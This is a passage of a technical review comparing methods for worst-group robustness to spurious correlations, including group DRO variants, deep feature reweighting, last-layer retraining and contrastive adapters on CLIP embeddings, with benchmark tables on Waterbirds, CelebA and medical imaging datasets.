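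The table shows worst-group accuracy. Hierarchical DRO moves each representation a limited distance in the direction that raises its loss, to train the network for changes within a group as well. Bi-HDRO and Bi-PG-DRO are the versions by Shen and colleagues, which use validation data to learn settings that are normally fixed in advance.

| Method | Training groups | Colored MNIST | CelebA | CivilComments |
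|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Not used | 1.6% | 25.0% | 36.8% |
| Group DRO | Known | 71.3% | 59.2% | 34.8% |
| Hierarchical DRO | Known | 72.7% | 72.4% | 40.8% |
| Bi-HDRO | Known | 74.2% | 82.8% | 57.4% |
| XRM with group DRO | Inferred | 68.8% | 51.4% | 25.9% |
| PG-DRO | Predicted from a few labels | 64.3% | 66.7% | 16.1% |
| Bi-PG-DRO | Predicted from a few labels | 71.7% | 76.7% | 68.2% |

Adding glasses reduces group DRO's result on CelebA from its usual 89% or so to 59.2%. On CivilComments it does slightly worse than ERM. The learned versions do much better, but mostly for a reason unrelated to the movement of representations. The version with known groups still reaches 77.0% on CelebA without that movement, because it trains the encoder to lower the validation loss and so learns from group-labelled data that standard group DRO uses only to choose settings.

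Shen and colleagues didn't test CNC, but it would probably have a similar weakness, because its pairs contain only the variation present in the training set.

### Combining group DRO with representation learning

A single training run can combine group DRO with changes to the representation. SCER, a method by Park and colleagues, adds two terms to the worst-group loss. One penalises the classifier for relying on the direction in which groups of the same class differ, and the other rewards it for relying on the direction in which classes differ. SCER needs group labels for training and reaches a worst-group accuracy of 91.2% on Waterbirds and 91.4% on CelebA.

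The SCER comparison lists group DRO at 78.6% and 89.0%, so SCER seems to gain almost 13 points on Waterbirds. But those group DRO figures come from an earlier benchmark, and Sagawa and colleagues report 91.4% for group DRO on Waterbirds, slightly higher than SCER's result. The extra terms may therefore help less than the comparison suggests.

Another option is to train the representation first and use group DRO afterwards. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (July 2026) does this in three steps:

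1. A detection model and a segmentation model find the bird and separate it from its background. An image generator then creates four new backgrounds for it, an ocean, a lake, mountains and a forest. If the detector can't find the bird in a generated image, the method discards that image.
2. The encoder trains for 10 epochs with a contrastive loss. Two versions of the same bird on different backgrounds are a positive pair, and all other images in the batch are negatives, including those of the same class.
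3. The whole network trains for six epochs with class labels. For the first two, all groups have equal weight, and after that group DRO adjusts the weights. The early layers learn at a tenth of the classifier's rate, which protects the representation from step 2.

The new backgrounds considerably weaken the correlation between bird type and background. Each bird has two water and two land versions in addition to its original image, so the expanded training set of 23,780 images contains about 2,200 waterbirds on land. A rule that used only the background would classify 59% of the expanded set correctly, compared with 95% of the original set.

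The paper also tests the method on MetaShift, where the classes are cats and dogs, and on a part of NICO++ with foxes and wolves. Each cell shows worst-group and average accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Waterbirds | MetaShift | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70.8 / 91.6 | 61.3 / 73.9 | 74.9 / 90.9 |
| Group DRO | 91.6 / 93.4 | 67.1 / 72.9 | 76.1 / 91.3 |
| New backgrounds, contrastive training, then group DRO | 92.5 / 95.4 | 81.7 / 82.6 | 87.4 / 94.0 |

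On Waterbirds the lead over plain group DRO is 0.9 points, less than group DRO's standard deviation of 1.3. On the other two datasets it is 14.6 and 11.3 points. The difference makes sense, because every Waterbirds test group also occurs in training. In MetaShift, all the test animals are on shelves, and in NICO++ they appear in autumn scenes or dim light, settings that don't occur in training. Reweighting the training groups can't prepare a network for these settings, but a wide range of generated backgrounds can at least teach it to ignore the setting. The MetaShift and NICO++ test sets are small, however, with 460 and 649 images.

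On Waterbirds, the method's worst-group accuracy falls from 92.5% to 89.6% without contrastive training, to 87.7% without the two epochs of equal weights, and to 85.8% when all layers learn at the same rate. All three results are below the 91.6% that plain group DRO reaches on the original images. Generated images and group DRO alone therefore didn't improve on plain group DRO. Using different learning rates across layers, which protects the learned representation, mattered more than any other part tested.

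This approach needs an attribute that a segmentation model can separate from the object. Waterbirds suits it unusually well because its birds are pasted in. Gender in CelebA can't be cut out and replaced in the same way. CNC doesn't have this restriction, because it needs only pairs of existing examples.

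## When retraining only the last layer is enough

CNC and group DRO both update the whole network, on the assumption that the encoder needs to change. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that on the usual benchmarks the problem is mainly in the final linear layer. In their account, an ERM encoder already represents both the bird and the background, but the final layer gives the background too much weight. Fitting a new linear layer, which takes minutes, would then be enough.

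### Evidence that the encoder represents the bird

To test this, they trained networks by ERM on versions of Waterbirds with different correlation strengths, then tested each network on ordinary images and on the same birds against a plain grey background. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Training images | Ordinary test images | Grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% with matching background | 91.9% | 94.7% |
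| 95% with matching background | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% with matching background | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey background only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

When the background is removed, even the network trained without any exceptions to the spurious correlation recognises birds almost as well as one trained only on images with grey backgrounds. The class score for a full image is also close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone. A misleading background therefore shifts the score without stopping the network from processing the bird, and a new linear layer can remove that shift.

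### Deep feature reweighting

Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), has five steps:

1. Train a network by ERM on the ordinary training set, without group labels.
2. Discard the final layer, freeze the encoder and compute the representation of every example in a held-out set with group labels. Rescale each entry to mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
3. Make a balanced subset by keeping the whole of the smallest group and drawing the same number of examples at random from each of the others. The smallest groups in the Waterbirds validation set have 133 images, so the subset has 532.
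4. Fit a logistic regression to this subset.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with ten random subsets and average the ten sets of weights.

With classes coded as $y_i = \pm 1$, the regression minimises

$$\lVert w \rVert_1 + C \sum_i \log\!\left(1 + e^{-y_i(w\cdot z_i + b)}\right),$$

where $\lVert w \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. A small $C$ means a strong penalty, which sets many weights to exactly zero. DFR chooses $C$ from seven values by fitting on half of the validation set and measuring worst-group accuracy on the other half. It then refits on the full set.

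The penalty matters because the classifier's 2,048 weights are fit to only about 500 examples. Without it, worst-group accuracy falls from 92.9% to 87.7% on Waterbirds and from 88.3% to 86.0% on CelebA. Averaging three fits raises accuracy on CelebA from about 85% for a single fit to 88.6%. Refitting the last block of layers on the same small set lowers accuracy to 90.7% on Waterbirds and 83.0% on CelebA, and refitting the whole network from scratch lowers it to 35.6% and 77.8%.

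### When reweighting can and cannot work

Suppose the encoder outputs two numbers. The first is +1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds, plus random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The second is exactly +1 for water and −1 for land. If the classes are equally common and a share $\rho$ of the examples have the matching background, the ideal logistic regression has the weights

$$w_{\text{bird}} = \frac{2}{\sigma^2}, \qquad w_{\text{background}} = \log\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}.$$

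With $\sigma = 0.6$ and $\rho = 0.95$, the weights on the bird feature and the background are 5.56 and 2.94. A waterbird on land whose bird feature is 0.4 gets a score of $5.56 \times 0.4 - 2.94 = -0.72$, so the classifier labels it a landbird. On balanced data, $\rho$ is 0.5 and the background weight is zero, so the score becomes 2.22 and the prediction is correct.

| Bird feature | Majority groups, biased data | Minority groups, biased data | Every group, balanced data |
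|---|---|---|---|
| Clear ($\sigma = 0.6$) | 99.5% | 78.3% | 95.2% |
| Very noisy ($\sigma = 3$) | 100% | 0% | 63.1% |
| Missing | 100% | 0% | 50% |

Reweighting removes the background's influence just as completely in all three rows, but it repairs the classifier only in the first. In the other two, the classifier has little or nothing left to identify the bird with.

Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on only the digit half of images that joined a digit and a vehicle, then refitted its last layer to recognise the vehicle. It reached 61.4% accuracy. A network trained on full images in which the digit always agreed with the label did about the same, so it had learned almost nothing about vehicles. But when coats and dresses replaced the vehicles, the digit-only network reached 92.1%. Good accuracy after refitting therefore doesn't prove that the encoder learned the feature from the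 training data, since generic image features can be enough.

Pretraining on ImageNet often supplies such features. Without it, ERM on Waterbirds has a worst-group accuracy of 6.9%, and DFR raises this only to 53.9%, probably because 4,795 images are too few to learn about birds from scratch. On the much larger CelebA, DFR still reaches 85.0% without pretraining.

### Results on the benchmarks

The table shows worst-group accuracy followed by average accuracy, in per cent, as Kirichenko and colleagues report them. The CNC and group DRO results come from earlier papers.

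| Dataset | ERM | CNC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 / 98.1 | 88.5 / 90.9 | 91.4 / 93.5 | 92.9 / 94.2 |
| CelebA | 46.9 / 95.3 | 88.8 / 89.9 | 88.9 / 92.9 | 88.3 / 91.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 / 82.8 | – | 77.7 / 81.4 | 74.7 / 82.1 |
| CivilComments-WILDS | 55.6 / 92.1 | 68.9 / 81.7 | 69.9 / 88.9 | 70.1 / 87.2 |

DFR does much better than CNC on Waterbirds and equally well on CelebA and CivilComments-WILDS, and its average accuracy is higher on all three. On Colored MNIST with 99.5% matching colours, it reaches 80.4%, compared with 77.4% for CNC. It is clearly worse than group DRO only on MultiNLI.

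The comparison with CNC is uneven because DFR fits its classifier to the group-labelled validation examples that CNC uses only for tuning. On Waterbirds, this gives DFR 133 additional training images of waterbirds on land.

Two variants of DFR remove this advantage by fitting the last layer to a balanced subset of the training set, which requires group labels for that set. In the first, the encoder has already trained on the same images, and worst-group accuracy is 90.2% on Waterbirds but only 80.7% on CelebA. Kirichenko and colleagues attribute the loss to the encoder memorising minority images, so that their representations differ from those of new minority images. The second variant excludes minority images from the encoder's training and uses them only to train the last layer, reaching 89.9% on Waterbirds and 89.0% on CelebA. CNC with true attribute labels for the training set reached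 90.1% and 89.2%, so the two approaches perform almost equally well with the same labelled data.

Waterbirds is also a weak test of what an encoder learns. A ResNet-50 encoder pretrained on ImageNet and never trained on Waterbirds reaches 88.7% with DFR, slightly above CNC. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) therefore warns against using the dataset as a main measure of feature learning. On CelebA, the same ImageNet encoder reaches only 73.1%.

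### Where group DRO's gain comes from

If group DRO improved the encoder, its advantage over ERM should remain when both networks get a new last layer fitted in the same way. Izmailov and colleagues ran this test, and the table gives worst-group accuracy before and after DFR, with early stopping for group DRO. FMoW consists of satellite images in 62 classes, with world regions as groups, and this version of CivilComments has four groups instead of 16.

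| Dataset | ERM | ERM, then DFR | Group DRO | Group DRO, then DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69% | 91% | 91% | 90% |
| CelebA | 44% | 89% | 91% | 91% |
| FMoW | 31% | 42% | 33% | 43% |
| MultiNLI | 67% | 73% | 74% | 73% |
| CivilComments | 61% | 79% | 80% | 77% |

After DFR, the two encoders are within two points of each other on every dataset. DFR also does not improve the best group DRO networks, except on FMoW, where the held-out images are more recent than the training images and closer to the test set. Group DRO therefore seems to gain mainly by weighting existing features better.

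Regularisation follows the same pattern. Of the networks tested on CelebA, the ERM network with no weight decay had the lowest worst-group accuracy before DFR and the highest after it. The strong penalties that group DRO needs may therefore also act mostly through the last layer.

This test measures how well a linear classifier can predict the class from the representation, not whether the representation still encodes the background or gender. The results are consistent with the earlier finding that a group DRO encoder for CelebA supports the gender shortcut almost as readily as an ERM encoder does. Izmailov and colleagues didn't include CNC, so their results don't rule out that contrastive training produces a better encoder. On these benchmarks, though, an ERM encoder leaves little room for improvement. With a stronger pretrained network, ConvNeXt Large, ERM followed by DFR reached 97.2%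 on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA.

### Variants that need fewer group labels

Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, replace the balanced subset with weights. Their method, AFR, trains a network by ERM on 80% of the training set and refits the last layer on the other 20%. If $\hat{p}_i$ is the probability that the first network gives to the correct class of held-out example $i$, its weight is

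$$\mu_i = \frac{\beta_{y_i}\, e^{-\gamma \hat{p}_i}}{\sum_j \beta_{y_j}\, e^{-\gamma \hat{p}_j}},$$

where $\beta_y$ is one divided by the number of held-out examples in class $y$, and $\gamma$ controls how strongly the weights favour badly predicted examples. The new layer $\phi$ minimises

$$\sum_i \mu_i\,\ell(x_i, y_i; \phi) + \lambda \lVert \phi - \hat{\phi} \rVert^2.$$

The second term keeps it close to the original layer $\hat{\phi}$.

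With $\gamma = 4.4$, AFR gives an image whose correct class was predicted with 5% probability about 63 times the weight of an image from the same class predicted with 99% probability. On Waterbirds, this setting gives each group between 15% and 31% of the total weight. The first network needs no early stopping or special penalty, because its mistakes on images it hasn't trained on reveal the minority groups. On average, AFR takes 6% longer than ERM, compared with 550% longer for CNC.

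AFR does less well on CelebA, where the first model also predicts blonde women poorly. These women outnumber blond men 14 to one in the held-out set, so they get most of the extra weight. With group-balanced weights, worst-group accuracy would be about 86% instead of 82.0%. Qiu and colleagues also trained a small network to find the best possible weights from the first model's predictions and the class labels, and it couldn't balance the groups either. CNC may do better on CelebA partly because its clusters come from the full representation, which contains more information than the predictions.

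LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, propose selective last-layer finetuning (SELF). SELF selects held-out examples for which the final ERM network and an early-stopped version make different predictions. These contain a larger share of minority examples than the full held-out set. SELF then finetunes the existing last layer on them instead of fitting a new one. It needs class labels only for the selected examples, as few as 20, and uses group labels only for tuning. LaBonte et al. also tested a simpler baseline that refits the last layer on class-balanced data.

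| Method | Use of group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-balanced retraining | None | 92.6% | 73.7% | 64.7% |
| AFR | Tuning | 90.4% | 82.0% | 73.4% |
| SELF | Tuning | 93.0% | 83.9% | 70.7% |
| DFR, LaBonte and colleagues | Fitting and tuning | 92.4% | 87.0% | 70.8% |
| DFR, Kirichenko and colleagues | Fitting and tuning | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% |

The Waterbirds results for class-balanced retraining and SELF look better than they are because both methods use half of the validation set, where each class is already split evenly between the two backgrounds. Balancing the classes therefore balances the groups too. CelebA's validation set is as skewed as its training set, and class balancing alone scores 13 points lower than DFR there. AFR's 90.4% on Waterbirds is more impressive because its held-out images come from the skewed training set and include only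 about 11 waterbirds on land.

The table also suggests that DFR may not need to discard data until the groups are equal in size. Kirichenko and colleagues consider this step essential, because sampling the groups with equal frequency instead gave only 67.7% on CelebA. The version by LaBonte and colleagues uses equal sampling and reaches 87.0%, so other differences in training probably caused the low result.

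LaBonte and colleagues had earlier found that retraining the last layer on held-out data helped even when that data had the same group imbalance as the training set, which they called a "free lunch". In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) first suspected that the cause was neural collapse, in which the training representations of each class converge towards a single point determined mostly by the majority group. Held-out examples would not have collapsed, so a new classifier trained on them might find a better boundary. But collapse didn't seem to occur within the usual number of epochs on any of the four datasets they tested.

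Group balance explained the results. Retraining the last layer brought no improvement over ERM when the held-out set had the same group balance as the training set. Class-balanced retraining and AFR work mainly because they balance the groups indirectly. Likewise, in the two-number example, refitting on data with 95% matching backgrounds gives the background a weight of 2.94 again.

### Evidence against sufficiency

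Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied DFR to photographs of skin lesions. In the training set, 46% of benign lesions have a coloured patch next to them, while no malignant lesion does. To create the missing group, they pasted patches onto malignant images in the validation and test sets.

| Group | ERM | DFR |
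|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues report a gain of 21 points on the worst group, but they measure it on the group that was worst under ERM. After DFR, the worst group is benign lesions without a patch, so worst-group accuracy rises by 13 points, from 64.4% to 77.7%. The false-alarm rate in that group rises from about 6% to 22%.

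In the ERM column, adding a patch hardly changes accuracy on malignant lesions, which suggests that patches aren't the main problem for that class. Only 12% of the training images are malignant, and correcting that imbalance may account for much of DFR's gain. The patch still appears to matter after DFR, since accuracy is higher with a patch than without one in both classes, by 18 and 13 points. A general link between patches and benign lesions can't explain both differences. The new layer may have learned to recognise pasted patches, which appear only on malignant lesions in the validation set.

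Le and colleagues also used heatmaps to examine individual entries of the representation. DFR set 96% of the weights to zero, including those of entries that responded only to the patch. But some of the remaining entries responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one. Reweighting can't recover information about the lesion that is missing from such an entry, although other entries may still contain it. Le and colleagues caution that heatmaps can be inaccurate and that the findings may not extend to other datasets.

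In April 2026, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* compared DFR with group DRO on small image datasets, most of which had 800 training images and eight examples in each minority group. The networks were ResNet-18s without pretraining, and group DRO continued training all layers of the biased networks. Group DRO had higher worst-group accuracy than DFR in seven of nine cases. Worst-group accuracy averaged 48.4% for group DRO, 35.8% for DFR and 22.3% before correction. Group DRO had higher accuracy averaged over groups in only five cases.

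These conditions were unusually hard for DFR because the study refitted the last layer on training images, usually 32 in total, to give every method the same data. The networks already classified most of these sets perfectly, so the loss was close to zero and the weights barely changed. On microscope images of ovarian follicles, where DFR had 93 images per group and the network still misclassified some of them, DFR beat group DRO, 70.8% to 66.7%. The study shows that refitting on a few memorised images is ineffective, but it doesn't test DFR with the held-out data it was designed for.

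### A linear probe before a contrastive second stage

Researchers can use DFR as a test before training a second network. They freeze the ERM encoder, fit a regularised linear classifier to group-balanced held-out data and measure its worst-group accuracy on other held-out examples. If that accuracy reaches the target, a contrastive second stage has little to add. DFR at least matches CNC's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CivilComments-WILDS, and falls half a percentage point short on CelebA.

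The test usually needs no additional labels, because CNC already requires a validation set with group labels for tuning. Cross-validation makes the best use of this set by repeatedly fitting the classifier on most of it and testing on the rest, until every example has been tested. Even so, an accuracy of 90% measured on 133 waterbirds on land has a standard error of 2.6 points, so the test can't reliably detect small differences in accuracy.

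If the probe falls short, refitting it on a quarter, half and all of the labelled data helps show why. If accuracy is still rising with all the data, that points to a shortage of labelled minority examples. If accuracy levels off below the target, that suggests the encoder doesn't represent the class well enough for a linear classifier, and only then is there a good case for retraining the encoder. Even so, a contrastive stage may fail if the training set has too few images, as with Waterbirds without pretraining.

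When there are very few group labels, a failed probe is weak evidence about the encoder. Qiu and colleagues found that with 0.5% of the Waterbirds validation set, about five images, DFR overfitted and did worse than ERM. AFR used the same images only for tuning and came close to its best result. On CelebA, DFR overtook AFR once enough labels were available.

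## Contrastive training on top of a frozen pretrained model

Refitting the last layer works when the encoder already represents the class well. The same idea applies to large pretrained models, which provide general features without any training on the benchmark. The usual example is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. Its image encoder and text encoder were trained on about 400 million pictures and captions from the web so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors, called embeddings. Retraining such a model takes a lot of compute, and some models are available only through a service that returns embeddings. Several methods therefore compute each image's embedding once and train only a small network on top.

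### Zero-shot classification, linear probes and adapters

Zero-shot classification uses no training images. The text encoder turns a prompt for each class, such as "This is a picture of a waterbird", into an embedding $v_c$. With all embeddings rescaled to length 1, the probability of class $c$ for an image with embedding $u$ is

$$p(c \mid u) = \frac{e^{\,u \cdot v_c/\tau}}{\sum_{k} e^{\,u \cdot v_k/\tau}}.$$

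CLIP's default temperature is very low, at $\tau = 0.01$, so even small differences in similarity matter.

A linear probe is a linear classifier fitted to the embeddings of the training images. An adapter is a small network that changes the image embedding before the comparison with the class embeddings:

$$f(u) = W_2^\top \sigma(W_1^\top u).$$

Here $W_1$ usually reduces the embedding to 128 numbers, $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero, and $W_2$ restores the original size. For CLIP's ResNet-50 encoder, the adapter has 263,424 parameters, about 1% as many as a full ResNet-50.

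In *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness*, Zhang and Ré (2022) compared the three approaches on nine datasets. Zhang is also the first author of the CNC paper. The table shows worst-group accuracy with CLIP's ResNet-50 on four of the datasets. Living-17 has 17 animal classes, and its groups are subclasses, such as gibbons and gorillas in the ape class. CIFAR-10.02 combines small photographs from two sources, which define the groups.

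| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | Living-17 | CIFAR-10.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 36.6% | 74.0% | 6.0% | 39.1% |
| Linear probe | 7.9% | 11.9% | 53.3% | 51.3% |
| Adapter | 60.8% | 36.1% | 70.7% | 68.8% |

On CelebA, ordinary training of the adapter raises average accuracy from 81.9% to 94.2% but lowers worst-group accuracy from 74.0% to 36.1%. The adapter learns the skew in CelebA's labels, whereas CLIP's zero-shot classifier was never trained on those labels. On Waterbirds, the linear probe has an average accuracy of 93.5%, close to the 95% of a rule that uses only the background.

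A weighted combination of the CelebA linear probe and the zero-shot classifier reaches a worst-group accuracy of 85.6%, far above either alone, probably because the two classifiers fail on different groups.

### How contrastive adapters work

Zhang and Ré's remedy is to train the adapter with a contrastive loss, using the pretrained model in place of CNC's first stage:

1. Compute all training embeddings and a zero-shot prediction for each image.
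2. Take as anchor an image whose prediction is wrong.
3. Draw positives at random from images of the same class whose predictions are right.
4. Find the anchor's nearest neighbours among images of other classes, and draw the negatives from these.
5. Update the adapter with the contrastive loss on these examples.
6. Update it again with cross-entropy on a resampled batch, in which wrongly and correctly predicted images of each class are equally common.

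Steps 5 and 6 alternate throughout training. The resampling in step 6 prevents cross-entropy from pulling the groups apart again.

For Waterbirds and CelebA, Zhang and Ré got the predictions in step 1 by clustering the embeddings, as CNC does, rather than from class names, because this gave better worst-group accuracy on the validation set. Like CNC, the method therefore needs group labels for tuning. The published pseudo-code for step 3 doesn't require positives to share the anchor's class. The other conditions ensure this with two classes but not with 17, so step 3 is worth checking when implementing the method.

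The contrastive loss compares each positive with the negatives only, like ε-SupInfoNCE with $\epsilon = 0$, and averages over the positives. Embeddings take little memory, so Zhang and Ré could use 2,048 positives and 2,048 negatives per anchor on most datasets, compared with 17 of each for CNC on Waterbirds. This makes the loss harder to minimize. If all positives have one similarity to the anchor and all negatives have another, then at $\tau = 0.1$ the positives' similarity must be 0.99 higher to bring the loss within 0.1 of its minimum. In CNC's batches, a difference of 0.23 is enough.

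However, the search for hard negatives has no effect on Waterbirds, because the published settings take negatives from the 4,096 nearest images of the other class, and the training set has only 3,682 landbirds and 1,113 waterbirds. The search therefore returns the whole class, and only the softmax weighting favours hard negatives. On CelebA the search is selective, as 4,096 is 17% of the images of blond people and 3% of the other images.

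### Results by model and dataset

The next table shows worst-group accuracy followed by average accuracy, in per cent. ViT-L/14 is a larger CLIP encoder. The reweighted probe is DFR fitted with inferred groups instead of true ones, using the better of two versions for each dataset.

| Encoder and method | Waterbirds | CelebA | Living-17 | CIFAR-10.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, adapter | 60.8 / 96.0 | 36.1 / 94.2 | 70.7 / 94.0 | 68.8 / 86.0 |
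| ResNet-50, reweighted probe | 63.9 / 91.8 | 89.6 / 91.8 | 46.7 / 89.4 | 45.0 / 75.0 |
| ResNet-50, contrastive adapter | 83.7 / 89.4 | 90.0 / 90.7 | 62.0 / 90.9 | 60.7 / 80.9 |
| ViT-L/14, adapter | 78.4 / 97.8 | 36.7 / 94.2 | 82.7 / 98.2 | 87.0 / 96.9 |
| ViT-L/14, reweighted probe | 65.9 / 96.1 | 83.7 / 91.2 | 84.0 / 98.5 | 85.5 / 96.6 |
| ViT-L/14, contrastive adapter | 86.9 / 96.2 | 84.6 / 90.4 | 80.0 / 97.5 | 82.2 / 96.1 |

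On Waterbirds, the contrastive adapter clearly leads, reaching between 80.7% and 86.9% with all seven encoders Zhang and Ré tried. Its gain over zero-shot is less certain, because the paper's appendix gives a zero-shot accuracy of 49.8% for the ResNet-50 instead of 36.6%. On CelebA, its lead over the reweighted probe is less than one point with either encoder, so most of the improvement comes from balancing the inferred groups.

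A plain adapter does better on Living-17 and CIFAR-10.02. With the ResNet-50, it also does better on three others, for a total of five out of nine datasets. Zhang and Ré suggest that plain adapters work better when the groups are balanced. That fits Living-17, where the groups in a class are nearly the same size, but in CIFAR-10.02 one source can supply nine times as many images of a class as the other. A better explanation may be that neither dataset has a strong shortcut. The source of a photograph is little help in predicting what it shows, so the contrastive loss has little to remove.

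CNC, which retrains the full model, reaches 88.5% on Waterbirds and 88.8% on CelebA. With the better encoder for each dataset, the contrastive adapter scores slightly lower on Waterbirds and slightly higher on CelebA. On a P100 GPU, the adapter trains on Waterbirds in about 30 minutes, while CNC's two stages take 3.3 hours.

### How much the contrastive loss adds

CNC's experiments never tested its balanced batches without the contrastive loss. For adapters, Zhang and Ré ran this test on Waterbirds.

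| Training | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampled cross-entropy only | 56.3% | 68.8% | 56.7% | 70.2% | 75.1% |
| Contrastive loss only | 60.7% | 37.8% | 23.1% | 77.7% | 82.4% |
| Both | 83.7% | 82.0% | 80.7% | 83.1% | 86.9% |

Adding the contrastive loss to resampled cross-entropy raises worst-group accuracy by 17.9 points on average. This gain is better evidence for a contrastive loss than anything in the CNC paper, at least on this dataset. Resampling alone is slightly worse than ordinary adapter training for both encoders in the previous table. The contrastive loss alone is unreliable, with standard deviations of up to 12 points, because it doesn't tie an image to its own class embedding.

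Large batches help only a little. Even with one positive and one negative per anchor, the adapter does much better than zero-shot classification.

### Training with 100 images

A small network trained on good features should need less data than a full network. To test this, Zhang and Ré drew small subsets of Waterbirds that kept the original group proportions. They compared contrastive adapters with Spread Spurious Attribute (SSA), which retrains a whole ResNet-50 after learning to predict groups from a few group labels. The adapters' worst-group accuracy was 25.9 points higher with 250 images and 42.6 points higher with 100, where the smallest group has one image.

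The paper also reports that, with 100 images, the adapter beat zero-shot classification by 20.8 points and SSA fell 17.6 points short of zero-shot. Those figures imply a gap of 38.4 points between the adapter and SSA, not 42.6, but the adapter's advantage is large either way. The experiment reduces the training set, but the paper doesn't mention reducing the validation set. If the validation set kept its usual size, its 133 labelled waterbirds on land guided the choice of settings, so the method used far more than 100 labelled images.

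### Contrastive feature recalibration

You, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Multi-modal Representations*, propose a related method, contrastive feature recalibration (CFR). It trains only CLIP's projection head, the final layer of the image encoder. A first run with cross-entropy identifies the training images that this head misclassifies, and these become the anchors. Positives are correctly classified images of the same class, together with the class centroid, a running average of such images:

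$$c_y \leftarrow (1-\gamma)\,c_y + \gamma\,\bar{z}_P,$$

where $\bar{z}_P$ is the mean representation of the current positives and $\gamma$ sets how fast the centroid moves. The centroid gives every anchor in a class a common, stable target. A second loss covers the whole training set, raising cosine similarity within classes and lowering it between them, so that the head doesn't overfit to the few misclassified images.

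The table shows each method's worst-group accuracy with CLIP's ResNet-50, then with CLIP's vision transformer (ViT). Only the method in the last row uses group labels for training. CheXpert is a dataset of chest X-rays.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CheXpert | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNC | 61.2 / 84.5 | 63.9 / 79.2 | 45.1 / 58.9 | 78.3 / 92.2 |
| Contrastive adapter | 69.9 / 86.1 | 64.0 / 76.1 | 42.8 / 49.6 | 77.9 / 91.3 |
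| CFR, nearest negatives | 76.6 / 87.6 | 73.2 / 84.1 | 52.7 / 63.7 | 81.5 / 93.4 |
| CFR, random negatives | 76.9 / 88.2 | 73.7 / 84.8 | 54.4 / 64.1 | 81.5 / 93.7 |
| DFR with group labels | 73.2 / 89.7 | 82.2 / 85.6 | 60.6 / 68.1 | 83.1 / 92.3 |

Random negatives do at least as well as nearest neighbours in all eight comparisons, but the difference is mostly less than a point. You et al. suspect that nearest neighbours need larger batches. Removing the centroid lowers accuracy by 0.9 to 4.9 points when the negatives are random. The loss on the whole training set matters mainly for the ResNet-50, where removing it lowers accuracy on Waterbirds from 76.9% to 69.7%.

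CFR makes the ResNet-50 more robust but lowers its average accuracy on Waterbirds to 77.6%, compared with 94.1% for ordinary fine-tuning. With the ViT, CFR's average accuracy is 96.8%.

### SpurCon

The methods above use the pretrained model's mistakes or clusters to guess which images break the correlation. *SpurCon* instead has an expert label the spurious attribute in ten images from each group, or 40 images for two classes and two attribute values. The method averages the embeddings of the labeled images for each attribute value, then assigns every other image the value whose average is more similar to its own embedding. Ranking images by this similarity gives an AUC for the attribute of 95.4% on Waterbirds, 97.3% on CheXpert and 80.9% on ISIC 2020, a set of skin-lesion photographs.

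A small network then trains on the embeddings with a contrastive loss that divides an anchor's positives into three sets. The division uses class, attribute, and an ID that marks images likely to look alike. The ID is the patient in the medical datasets and the bird's species in Waterbirds.

| Set | Class | ID | Attribute | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Same | Same | Different | 4 |
| 2 | Same | Same | Same | 2 |
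| 3 | Same | Different | Any | 1 |

If $\ell_{ip}$ is the logarithm of positive $p$'s softmax share, the loss for anchor $i$ is

$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\sum_{k=1}^{3} \frac{\alpha_k}{|P_k(i)|}\sum_{p \in P_k(i)} \ell_{ip},$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the weight of set $P_k(i)$. Because the loss averages within each set, rare pairs count for much more than the weights suggest. If the sets contain 2, 10 and 60 images, a pair in the first gets 120 times the weight of a pair in the third. The negatives are all images of other classes in the batch. After training, a logistic regression classifies the network's outputs.

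On artificial images with known attributes, equal weights gave a worst-group accuracy of 60.3%, about the same as plain supervised contrastive training (61.2%). Raising only the first weight, which applies to pairs that differ only in the spurious attribute, gave 78.5%, and the full scheme gave 80.7%. These pairs therefore account for most of the improvement. The exact weights matter less. On ISIC 2020, where the values 4, 2 and 1 come from, raising the first weight to 50,000 changed worst-group accuracy by only 0.2 points.

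The comparison below shows worst-group and average accuracy as percentages. In CheXpert, the task is to tell scans of collapsed lungs from normal scans, and the attribute is a medical device such as a chest tube. In ISIC 2020, the task is to detect malignant lesions, and the attribute is a ruler in the photograph. The reweighted regression gives each group equal total weight, using the attribute labels that SpurCon inferred.

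| Method | Waterbirds | CheXpert | ISIC 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 58.1 / 89.0 | 35.6 / 63.9 | 0.0 / 98.2 |
| Reweighted logistic regression | 79.4 / 88.6 | 71.0 / 80.0 | 58.6 / 74.8 |
| JTT | 84.5 / 89.1 | 57.3 / 71.1 | 51.0 / 91.4 |
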